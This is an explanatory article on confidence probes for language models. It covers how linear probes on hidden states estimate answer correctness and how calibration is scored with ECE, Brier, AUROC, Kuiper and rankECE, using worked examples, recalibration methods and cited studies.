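# Confidence probes in language models: how their calibration is scored and whether they track errors

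## What a confidence probe is and what it would mean for it to be calibrated

A confidence probe is a small statistical model that takes a large language model's internal activations and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the language model's answer is right. Researchers fit the probe on answers they have already graded, then apply it to new ones. Such an estimate would be useful because language models word false answers as fluently and confidently as true ones, so the wording is a poor guide to which answers need checking. If answers scored 0.9 were wrong one time in ten, a user could accept those and check the answers scored 0.4 with a person or a search engine.

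### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector (a list of numbers) for that token's position, called a hidden state. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the last token of a question can depend on the whole question. The model turns the final layer's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process. Qwen3-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 40 layers, and each hidden state contains 5,120 numbers. Outsiders can probe these hidden states because Alibaba publishes the model's parameters. They couldn't do this through a service that returns only text.

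Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed probes as a way of looking inside image-recognition networks. They compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a system, which take a reading and leave the system as it was. For a yes-or-no target such as "is this answer right?", the linear probe has the form

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes the weighted sum into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting adjusts only w and b, while the language model stays frozen. The fitting problem is convex, meaning that it has no false optima in which the procedure could get stuck.

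A linear probe is restricted to a weighted sum so that it measures how accessible information is at a given layer. A more powerful classifier would blur this measurement because it could do more of the processing itself. Alain and Bengio found that probes on deeper layers of their trained networks predicted the correct class better, even though a later layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layer that feeds it. The information was better arranged in the deeper layers, so a simple classifier could use it.

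### From a trivia question to a probe score

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, for example, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B answer about 10,000 training questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions with reference answers. A second language model compared each answer with the reference and labelled it 1 for right or 0 for wrong; 73.5% were right. The researchers then fitted linear probes at all 40 layers and chose layer 24 using held-out TriviaQA questions.

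One TriviaQA question asks which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. Qwen3-14B was prompted to reason step by step, then write its answer and a confidence from 1 to 100. It proposed York in its reasoning, with a confidence of around 85%, and its final line read "York, 85". The probe takes the layer-24 hidden state at the last token before "York" in that line, multiplies each of its 5,120 numbers by the corresponding weight, and adds up the products and the constant. The sum was about 0.69, which corresponds to a probe score of 0.665. The reference answer is Glasgow, so the grade was 0.

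The reasoning has already named York when the probe reads the hidden state, so that state can carry traces of that answer and of the hesitation around it. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compares four probe positions: the last token of the prompt, the last token of the answer, the first token after the answer, and a control position inside the question. A probe at the end of the prompt can only score the question, because no answer exists yet, so every answer the model might go on to give receives the same score. Xi and colleagues tried seven positions and chose the one just before the answer, which was stable across models and datasets and always close to the best.

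The York answer alone can't show whether 0.665 was a bad score. At that score, about one answer in three should be wrong, and the York answer may be one of those. Only a large pool of graded answers can show whether that fraction is right.

### Three confidences for one answer

Besides the probe score, the answer "York" comes with two numbers that could serve the same purpose. The stated confidence is the 85 that the model wrote. The token probability is the probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer as it produced them; Xi and colleagues take the mean over the answer's tokens. Stated confidence requires only the text, token probability requires the model's output distribution, and a probe score requires the hidden states and a set of graded answers to fit the probe on. All three take little compute, roughly one run of the model.

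Token probability measures how likely a string of words is, and truth is only one of the things that make a string likely. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives an example from Facebook's OPT-6.7b. The false sentence "Humans don't need water" had a probability several hundred thousand times higher than a true sentence saying that water is essential for humans, mainly because the true one was longer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, but the model splits its probability between them. And once a chain of reasoning has named York, the token "York" in the final line is presumably very likely whether or not the reasoning was sound.

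Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in two ways in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They used multiple-choice questions in which each option is a single letter, so the model could not word the same answer in different ways. For open questions, they showed the model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of the "True" option, which they called P(True). This is still a token probability, but the token expresses a judgement about the answer.

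Stated confidence has a different weakness. The model generates the number 85 the same way it generates the rest of its text, so the number is not guaranteed to reflect whatever in the hidden states makes the answer likely to be right or wrong. Lin and colleagues note that stated numbers could match error rates over many questions and still misrepresent the model's internal state on any given question. A probe reads the hidden states directly, but its score depends on a second model, which someone else fitted on data they chose.

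### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated if each value it takes equals the fraction of answers given that value that are right, so 70% of the answers scored 0.7 are right. The idea long predates language models and comes from forecasting, where the standard question was whether it rained on 70% of the days with a forecast 70% chance of rain. A score discriminates well if right answers tend to get higher values than wrong ones, whatever those values are.

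A score can be well calibrated without ranking right answers above wrong ones, and vice versa. Suppose that a model answers 100 trivia questions and gets 73 right. A score that assigns 0.73 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, because 73% of the answers are right. But it is useless for deciding which answers to check, as Lin and colleagues observe of constant scores in general. Suppose instead that a score assigns 0.99 to each of the 73 right answers and 0.98 to each of the 27 wrong ones. It ranks the answers perfectly, and a threshold between the two values would catch every error. But it is poorly calibrated, because none of the answers scored 0.98 is right, when about 98% of them should be.

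Calibration and discrimination can also diverge in practice. Xi and colleagues cite a comparison of 80 language models by Tao and colleagues (2025), in which the models' ranks on the two properties were almost uncorrelated. That comparison did not concern probes, but it is a good reason not to infer a probe's calibration from how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. The formulas that measure these properties also have complications, and an uninformative score can do well on some of them.

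### From sorting statements to testing probabilities

Researchers were predicting a language model's correctness from its internal representations before the current generation of chatbots. *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) studied BlenderBot, a Facebook dialogue model that answered under 5% of TriviaQA questions correctly. BlenderBot gave confident-sounding answers to about 29% of the questions, and only 14% of those confident answers were right. Calibration was the goal from the start, so the researchers trained a "calibrator" on the model's representations to return the probability that an answer was correct, and used its output to adjust how much doubt the chatbot expressed.

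Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model can predict that it will get a question right before it has proposed any answer. They called the predicted probability P(IK), for "I know". For each TriviaQA question they sampled 30 answers. A question with 20 right answers appeared in the training data 20 times with the label "known" and 10 times with the label "not known". An extra output attached to the model learned to predict these labels. Training also adjusted the whole language model, so this was not a probe in the strict sense. The result shows what a model can learn to report rather than what a frozen model already contains.

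On new TriviaQA questions, the P(IK) scores of the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, were very well calibrated. Although P(IK) was not trained on arithmetic, it ranked arithmetic problems very well: 93% of the time, a problem the model usually solved scored higher than one it usually failed. But outside trivia the scores were often poorly calibrated, mostly because they were lower than the model's success rates.

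Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, companies and chemical elements, and recorded the hidden states of frozen OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B models as they processed each sentence. They then trained a small nonlinear neural network to label the sentences as true or false from the hidden states alone, and always tested it on a topic absent from its training. It labelled 71% of sentences correctly for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2, when guessing would give 50%. Giving OPT-6.7b a few worked examples and asking it directly achieved about 54%. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) later argued that a linear probe is enough in sufficiently large models, because these models represent the truth of simple statements linearly.

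These tests measured discrimination. Typically, half the statements are true and half are false, and the researcher counts how many land on the correct side of a threshold. That count hardly depends on whether statements scored 0.8 are true 80% of the time. Azaria and Mitchell had trouble with the scale of the scores when they applied their classifier to 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated. A true sentence outscored a false one about 76% of the time, but with the threshold at 0.5 only 64% of the labels were correct, because the classifier called some 70% of the sentences true when fewer than half were. Raising the threshold to about 0.88 brought accuracy to 71%. The set is small, but the results suggest that the scores ranked sentences usefully and were too high overall. Azaria and Mitchell noted that choosing a threshold in practice would require "some form of calibration".

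Calibration became a common test of probes only later. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) treats the outputs of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier as confidence scores and uses them as a baseline. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) wrote that most earlier probes separated correct predictions from incorrect ones, whereas theirs should output numbers that match actual accuracy. They studied language models that grade other models' answers, and fitted a linear probe by minimising the squared difference between its score and the 0-or-1 outcome. Xi and colleagues describe the earlier literature similarly, though they list a few probes before theirs whose calibration error had been reported, several of them for mathematics problems.

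### Four claims that often travel together

It is easy to slide from "a probe can tell right answers from wrong ones" to "the model has an accurate sense of its own uncertainty". At least four claims lie along that path, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Hidden states separate right answers from wrong ones.
2. Probe scores match error rates on average, over a whole pool of answers.
3. Probe scores match error rates for particular kinds of error as well.
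4. The uncertainty belongs to the language model, and the probe only reads it out.

The claim about separation has two readings, which makes it weaker than it sounds. A probe might distinguish questions the model can answer from those it cannot, yet be unable to tell whether "York" or "Glasgow" is correct when the model gives both answers to the same question.

A score can be calibrated on average even when it is far off for particular kinds of question, because the errors can cancel. Suppose 100 answers each have a score of 0.7, and 70 of them are right. Half are about capital cities, and 45 of those 50 are right. The other half are about dates, and only 25 of those 50 are right. The score is calibrated over all 100 answers but off by 20 percentage points for each kind of question. Someone who asked only about dates would expect 30% of the answers to be wrong, based on the score, but 50%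 would be.

The claim about ownership is different because even perfect probe scores might not settle it. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that a model trained to predict its own success could be learning "how hard is this question in general?" instead of anything about itself. If the model is frozen, the probe may be what learns this. Hidden states encode a question's topic and wording, so a probe trained on graded examples could learn that obscure topics go with wrong answers, even if the language model made no use of that connection. Alain and Bengio's experiments illustrate the general problem. On a standard set of images of handwritten digits, a probe on the input had an error rate of 8%, while a probe on the layers of an untrained network had an error rate of 2%. Because the network's weights were random, the probe could only have learned about digits from the labels.

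## How calibration is scored, and what each metric misses

In a small example, a probe scores ten answers. It gives five of them 0.9, and four of those are right. It gives the other five 0.3, and two of those are right. Accuracy is 0.8 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, so the high score is 0.1 too high and the low score is 0.1 too low. The example is small enough to work out the common metrics by hand and see how much their ratings of the same probe can differ.

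### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against score. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by score, usually ten bins of width 0.1, and draws one point per bin, with the bin's mean score on the horizontal axis and its share of right answers on the vertical axis. If the score is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. The ten answers produce one point below the diagonal, at (0.9, 0.8), and one above it, at (0.3, 0.4), so the score is too extreme in both directions.

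The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of correct answers in the bin, and conf(b) is the bin's mean score. For the ten answers, ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10, which means the score is off by ten percentage points on average. ECE is probably popular largely because it is easy to interpret.

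A constant score of 0.6 for all ten answers would have an ECE of zero, though it would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A score that varies can also have a low ECE just because it is nearly always high and the model is nearly always right. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes this limitation. Radharapu and colleagues found that the stated confidence of one of their judge models, which had 8 billion parameters, had an ECE of 0.007 on RewardBench, a test on which judges are mostly right, and 0.263 on the harder JudgeBench. The judge made fewer errors on RewardBench, so its habitual high confidence was usually justified, but it probably wasn't more aware of the errors it did make.

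### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score compares each score with its own outcome, without any bins. If p is the score and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

Brier = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

The probe's squared errors on the ten answers are 0.01 (four times), 0.81 (once), 0.49 (twice) and 0.09 (three times), which average to a Brier score of 0.21. The constant score of 0.6 gets 0.24. Lower is better, so the probe does better than the constant on the Brier score, although it did worse on ECE.

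Log loss has the same purpose but a different penalty:

log loss = −(1/n) Σ [y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

The log loss is 0.62 for the probe and 0.67 for the constant. Both metrics are proper scoring rules, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. They differ most in how much a confident mistake adds to the score. A wrong answer given a probability of 0.99 adds 0.98 to the Brier sum and 4.6 to the log-loss sum, and at a probability of exactly 1 the log loss is infinite. Both metrics can also be used to fit probes. Xi and colleagues minimised log loss, and Radharapu and colleagues minimised the Brier score.

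In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three terms:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is Σ (n_b / n) · (conf(b) − acc(b))², the squared counterpart of ECE. Despite the name, a low value is good.
- Resolution is Σ (n_b / n) · (acc(b) − ȳ)², where ȳ is the base rate, the overall share of right answers. It is high when the bins differ widely in accuracy.
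- Uncertainty is ȳ(1 − ȳ), which depends only on the base rate.

For the ten answers, reliability is 0.01. Resolution is 0.04, because the two bins have accuracies of 0.8 and 0.4 and the base rate is 0.6. Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the Brier score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21. For the constant, reliability and resolution are both 0, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.24. This decomposition is exact only if all the scores in a bin are equal. Xi and colleagues found that it reproduced their probes' Brier scores to within 0.001, but was off by 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence, which varied more within a bin.

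The uncertainty term makes Brier scores from different datasets hard to compare. Xi and colleagues' probe for Qwen3-14B had a Brier score of 0.081 on TriviaQA and a slightly better 0.076 on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions (lower is better). But Qwen3-14B got only 6.6% of the SimpleQA answers right, so uncertainty there was about 0.061, and giving every answer a 6.6% chance of being right would have beaten the probe. On TriviaQA, uncertainty was 0.197, and the probe removed more than half of it. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 language models with a "calibrated-random" baseline, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than the baseline. Part of the uncertainty term may also come from chance in which answer the model sampled. *On Calibration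 of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removes that part by scoring against expected accuracy.

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) applied the decomposition to three confidence scores for Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions. The first was the model's stated confidence, given as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The second came from a linear probe they trained to predict whether the model's sampled answers would disagree. The third was the agreement among ten sampled answers. On the 842 test questions for which all three were available, 28% of the answers were right.

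| Score | ECE, 10 bins | ECE, 15 bins | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Linear probe | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

ECE and the Brier score rank the three methods in opposite orders. Stated confidence has the lowest ECE because it stays close to the base rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, its recalibrated values never went above 0.50. Agreement among samples has twice the ECE but also twice the resolution, and it gets a better Brier score because the gain in resolution is larger than the loss in reliability.

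### AUROC and correlation

AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

The ten answers form 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. In 12 pairs, the right answer has a score of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.3. In two pairs, the wrong answer scores higher. The other ten are ties, and each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24 = 17/24, or about 0.71. A constant score gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

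Halving the probe's scores turns 0.9 into 0.45 and 0.3 into 0.15. The order of the answers doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 17/24. But the scores are now far too low. Answers scored 0.45 are right 80% of the time, answers scored 0.15 are right 40% of the time, and ECE rises to 0.30. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) state in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so no rescaling that preserves the order can change it.

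Correlation coefficients have the same limitation. Pearson's r measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, which can be any line with a positive slope, not just the diagonal. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks. Both are 0.41 for the ten answers, before and after the halving.

R-squared, the share of variance explained, does change with the halving if the researcher computes it directly from the scores, without first fitting a line. It then equals 1 − Brier/uncertainty. But noise in right-or-wrong labels keeps R-squared low even for a perfectly calibrated score. Suppose the probe had given 0.8 and 0.4, the exact accuracies of the two groups. Its R-squared would be only 0.17, because the scores don't distinguish the one wrong answer at 0.8 from the four right ones. The original scores get 0.125, and so would a perfectly calibrated score with a little less resolution.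 An R-squared close to 1 would leave little room for miscalibration, but the middling values common with 0-or-1 labels can come from either well or poorly calibrated scores.

| Scores for the two groups | ECE | Brier | Log loss | AUROC | Pearson r | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 (original) | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 (constant) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.50 | undefined | 0 |
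| 0.45 and 0.15 (halved) | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.41 | −0.22 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 (exact accuracies) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.17 |

So none of R-squared, Pearson's r and Spearman's ρ can establish calibration by itself, though some papers use "calibration" for quantities of this kind. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses it to mean how well a model's confidence ranks outcomes, which is discrimination. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports a "calibration correlation", the Pearson correlation between the midpoints of the score bins and the accuracies in those bins. With only two occupied bins, that correlation is 1 whenever the higher bin has the higher accuracy, so it would be 1 for both the original and the halved scores.

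### Do calibration and discrimination go together across models?

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the near-zero correlation across 80 models that Xi and colleagues cite, but the original result is narrower than the citation suggests.

Tao and colleagues tested the 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. They computed ECE and AUROC for three confidence signals: token probability, the confidence the model stated as a number, and the hedging in its wording, which a separate language model converted into a number. They describe the rank correlation between ECE and AUROC as "generally low or even close to zero", and report almost no correlation for hedging in particular.

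For stated confidence, their own tables show the opposite. Models with an ECE above 0.5 mostly had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.62. Those with an ECE below 0.10 had AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.79, except Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which had an ECE of 0.075 and an AUROC of only 0.58. Its accuracy was 91.5%, so this may be another case of high confidence that was usually justified.

The near-zero correlation for hedging may also be partly an artefact. Tao and colleagues noticed that small models often ignored the instructions or expressed no doubt. The judging model tended to rate such responses as uncertain, and many of them were wrong. This raised the small models' AUROC even though they were no better at recognising their own errors. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, had a higher AUROC on hedging than the 32-billion-parameter model in the same family (0.76 against 0.71) but a much worse ECE (0.36 against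 0.22). The comparison supports the conclusion that neither metric can replace the other, but it doesn't show that they are unrelated in general.

### Estimating ECE from limited data

ECE is meant to measure how far scores are from long-run accuracies, but a researcher has only a finite sample of graded answers. The first difficulty is that opposite errors inside one bin cancel. If answers with a score of 0.71 are right 79% of the time, and equally many answers with a score of 0.79 are right 71% of the time, a bin from 0.7 to 0.8 shows no error. Narrower bins would reveal these errors, but each bin would contain fewer answers, making its measured accuracy noisier.

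The number of bins can noticeably change the result. In Ghosh and colleagues' comparison, the probe nearly tied with stated confidence at 10 bins and looked clearly worse at 15. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of GPT-5.2's stated confidence on one benchmark differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, because the model mostly wrote a few round values, such as 95 and 100, and a small boundary shift moved many answers at once. Rankings often change less than the values do. When Tao and colleagues repeated their analysis with bins adapted to the distribution of scores, the results closely matched the originals.

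Some researchers let the data determine the bins. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses bins with equal numbers of answers, so that no bin is nearly empty, and bases the number of bins on the sample size (11 for 1,000 answers). *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep, which adds bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next.

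ECE is also biased upward, and no choice of bins removes this bias entirely. Because ECE adds up absolute gaps, random fluctuations in accuracy can't cancel between bins, and even a perfectly calibrated score will have a positive ECE in any realistic sample. The ten answers are an extreme case. If 0.9 and 0.3 were the exact long-run accuracies of the two groups, the observed accuracy in each group of five could still only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. It would always differ from the score by at least 0.1, so the ECE could not be below 0.10, and its average over many such samples would be about 0.15. An ECE of 0.10 on these ten answers is therefore no evidence of miscalibration.

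The bias is still visible in samples of hundreds. Xi and colleagues' probe had an ECE of 0.015 on its full set of 10,000 TriviaQA answers, but 0.028 to 0.053 on ten random subsets of 500. AUROC and the Brier score were more stable. Comparisons of ECE between papers should therefore take sample size into account.

Those 10,000 answers came from 1,000 questions with ten sampled answers each. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question ten times, the ten grades contain about as much information as one, so treating them as independent makes the error bars too narrow. Sarfati and colleagues, who studied models that forecast news events, handled this with a bootstrap by question. They randomly drew the same number of questions with replacement, kept all the answers to each question together, and recomputed the metric. They repeated this to see how much the metric varied.

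Xi and colleagues also used the bootstrap, with 5,000 repetitions. In one evaluation, their probe had an ECE of 0.014 on TriviaQA, with a 95% interval from 0.010 to 0.026. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because resampling adds noise, which tends to raise ECE. The bootstrap measures the spread of an estimate but does not correct its bias.

Finally, some answers can't be scored because the model doesn't state its confidence or states it in a form that software can't read. Tao and colleagues dropped 17% of responses on average for such reasons, and up to 5,000 of the 12,032 for Qwen3-0.6B. If the dropped responses are unusually bad, scoring only the rest makes the model look better than it is.

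Xi and colleagues checked whether missing scores affected their results by calculating ECE in three ways: on all answers with a readable score, on a common set of questions for which every method had enough scores, and on all answers with missing scores set to 0. Setting missing scores to 0 can make a method look better calibrated, because a score of 0 is perfectly calibrated for a wrong answer. On NQ-open, a set of questions from Google searches, only 72% of Qwen3-14B's answers had a readable stated confidence, and setting the rest to 0 lowered the ECE from 0.436 to 0.410. The probe's average ECE over four datasets barely changed across the three calculations (0.050, 0.049 and 0.047).

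### Metrics without bins

Statisticians have proposed several ways to avoid bins. The one that appears most in work on probes is the Kuiper statistic, which Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, recommend as a standard alternative to ECE. Sort the answers from the lowest score to the highest, and keep a running total of outcome minus score:

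C_k = (1/n) Σ (y_j − p_j), summed over the k lowest-scoring answers

Kuiper = max C_k − min C_k, with C_0 = 0

The total stays roughly flat where scores are calibrated, rises where they are too low, and falls where they are too high. The Kuiper statistic is the distance between the total's highest and lowest points, which equals the largest net miscalibration over any unbroken range of scores. The related Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the total's largest distance from zero.

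For the ten answers, C rises to 0.05 after the five low scores and returns to 0 after the five high ones. If we read C only at those points, the Kuiper statistic is 0.05. This is half the ECE, because Kuiper uses only the run of scores with the largest net gap, while ECE adds the sizes of all the gaps. However, the formula assumes that no two scores are equal, and Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues put ties in random order. Depending on that order, the ten answers would give a Kuiper statistic from 0.09 to 0.18. Ties are rare among probe scores but common among stated confidences, which cluster on a few values.

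Kuiper is also positive for a calibrated score in a finite sample, but its expected size is known. For large samples it is about 1.6 × √(Σ p(1 − p)) / n, which is never more than 0.8/√n. For 1,000 answers in the same proportions as the ten, the expected value for a calibrated score is about 0.02, so 0.05 or more would be unusually large. Kuiper needs no bin width, and it shrinks towards zero as a calibrated sample grows. ECE instead levels off above zero, at a "noise floor", if the researcher keeps narrowing the bins so that each holds only a few answers.

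Radharapu and colleagues use as their main metric a version of Kuiper that multiplies each difference y − p by the score p, so an error at a score of 0.9 counts three times as much as the same error at 0.3. This suits a system that accepts high-scoring answers and passes the rest to a person, but it barely penalizes a probe that is far too pessimistic about its low-scoring answers. Their Kuiper values are not comparable with unweighted ones.

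Bins are needed because a probe gives almost every answer a slightly different score, so nobody observes a large group of answers with a score of exactly 0.7132. Measuring the error at each score therefore requires the assumption that neighbouring scores have similar accuracies. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) show that without an assumption of this kind, every estimator of the true ECE can be badly wrong for some distribution of the data, however large the sample.

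Their alternative, rankECE, relies on neighbours directly. It sorts the answers by score, multiplies each answer's difference y − p by that of the next answer, and adds up the products:

rankECE = (1/n) Σ (y_i − p_i)(y_{i+1} − p_{i+1})

If the scores in some region are too low or too high, neighbouring differences tend to have the same sign (positive if too low, negative if too high), so their products are positive on average. If the scores are calibrated, the differences are independent noise and their products average to zero. This avoids a problem with squaring the gap in a bin, which turns noise into apparent error.

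On average, rankECE is never higher than the true squared calibration error, and it is only slightly lower unless the error varies erratically from one score to the next. For the ten answers with ties in random order, it averages −0.033, which is correctly no evidence of miscalibration in so small a sample. None of these metrics solves the constant-score problem.

### Recalibration

If scores are in the right order but on the wrong scale, a simple function can correct them. The usual methods differ in how flexible that function is. Two of them work on the log-odds of the score, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which for a linear probe is the weighted sum before the sigmoid σ is applied.

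Temperature scaling divides the log-odds z by a single number T, so that p′ = σ(z/T). With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.3 becomes about 0.40, which removes most of the error in the ten-answer example. A T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves it away. No T moves a score across 0.5, so temperature scaling can't fix the halved probe, which gave scores of 0.45 to answers that were right 80% of the time.

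Platt scaling adds a constant, p′ = σ(a · z + b), so it can shift all the scores up or down as well as stretch them. It would repair the halved probe. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing step function that best fits the outcomes, rather than using a fixed formula, and merges neighbouring scores wherever accuracy would otherwise fall as the score rises. Temperature and Platt scaling (with a positive a) preserve the order of the scores, so they don't change AUROC. Isotonic regression can create ties, which may change AUROC slightly.

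All of these functions are fitted to graded answers, which must be separate from those used for the final evaluation. On the ten answers, isotonic regression would replace 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.3 with 0.4, and ECE would drop to zero. This is because the new scores are the accuracies measured on those same ten answers, and another ten would almost certainly give different accuracies. The answers used to train the probe are also unsuitable for calibration, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit them more closely than new ones. Ghosh and colleagues therefore split each set of 500 questions into 300 for training, 100 for calibration and 100 for testing. All sampled answers to a question must be in the same part for the evaluation to be independent.

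When labels are scarce, researchers can fit the recalibration function on one part of the data, apply it to the rest, and rotate the parts until every answer has a score from a function fitted without its label. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) does this for a model's confidence scores on 1,065 items and averages the ECE over subsets of them. Depending on the binning rule, the average ECE was 0.133–0.156 for the original scores, 0.096–0.116 after isotonic regression, and 0.065–0.091 after temperature scaling. Temperature scaling, the simpler method, had the lowest average under all five binning rules, perhaps because isotonic regression fits a step function, which has more freedom to fit the noise in a small subset.

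Recalibration can make a weak score match a strong one on ECE. Xi and colleagues applied isotonic regression to Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on TriviaQA, which lowered its ECE from 0.178 to 0.013, about the same as the probe's 0.014. But its AUROC stayed at 0.825, below the probe's 0.948, and its Brier score was 0.128, worse than the probe's 0.080. The correction also did not carry over to EntityQuestions, another set of factual questions, where the same function left an ECE of 0.267.

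## What the probe is trained to predict

Most of the calculations so far compared a score with the grade of one answer. But a language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Asked ten times which UK city was the first to be European City of Culture, a model might give the correct answer, "Glasgow", seven times and "York" three times. A probe could predict single-answer correctness, which is 1 if a particular answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Or it could predict expected accuracy, which is how often the model gets the question right and would be about 0.7 here.

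### Single-answer correctness and expected accuracy

Expected accuracy, written μ, is the probability that a newly sampled answer is right. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they sample k answers and estimate it as c/k, where c is the number that are right. If the samples are independent, the estimate is right on average and has variance μ(1 − μ)/k. For μ = 0.7, its standard deviation is 0.14 with 10 samples and 0.046 with 100. Single-answer correctness is the noisiest of these estimates because it uses one sample and can only be 0 or 1.

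Yang and colleagues proved a simple relation between Brier scores for the two targets:

Brier against expected accuracy = expected Brier against single answers − average of μ(1 − μ)

The proof is short. Take one question with score s, and let C be 1 if the sampled answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Since C² = C, the expected squared error against a single answer is s² − 2sμ + μ. The squared error against expected accuracy is s² − 2sμ + μ². The difference is μ − μ², or μ(1 − μ), which is the variance of C. For the question with μ = 0.7, the numbers are:

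| Score | Expected Brier against single answers | Brier against expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25 | 0.2² = 0.04 |

The values differ by 0.21 in both rows, so 0.7 is the better confidence score for either target. Its Brier score of 0.21 looks mediocre, but it could not be improved without knowing which answer the model would sample.

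The relation holds only if every answer to a question gets the same score, as it does when the probe reads the end of the prompt. A probe that reads the hidden state after the answer could score "Glasgow" higher than "York". At best, it would give 1 to every "Glasgow" and 0 to every "York", for a Brier score of 0 against single answers but 0.21 against expected accuracy. Someone deciding whether to trust one answer needs the Brier score against single answers, while someone deciding which model should get a question, or how many attempts to make, needs the one against expected accuracy.

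Yang and colleagues tested this difference on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They predicted whether a model would solve each problem at least once in k attempts, using the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k. One predictor used the true grade of a single answer as p. Another used the score from a linear probe trained to predict expected accuracy from the problem alone. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the mean squared error for one attempt was 0.035 with the grade and 0.037 with the probe. For 16 attempts, it was 0.066 with the grade and 0.022 with the probe. The grade did worse at 16 attempts because a single wrong answer sets p to zero, which makes the forecast zero for any number of attempts. On harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the probe did better than the grade at 16 attempts for two of the three models.

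Expected accuracy depends on how the model samples as well as on the question. When Yang and colleagues cut the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to a quarter of its recommended value, average accuracy on three datasets changed by at most slightly over one percentage point. The ranking of questions by expected accuracy also stayed nearly the same on TriviaQA, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.95. The correlations were only 0.64 to 0.84 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that the models nearly always solve.

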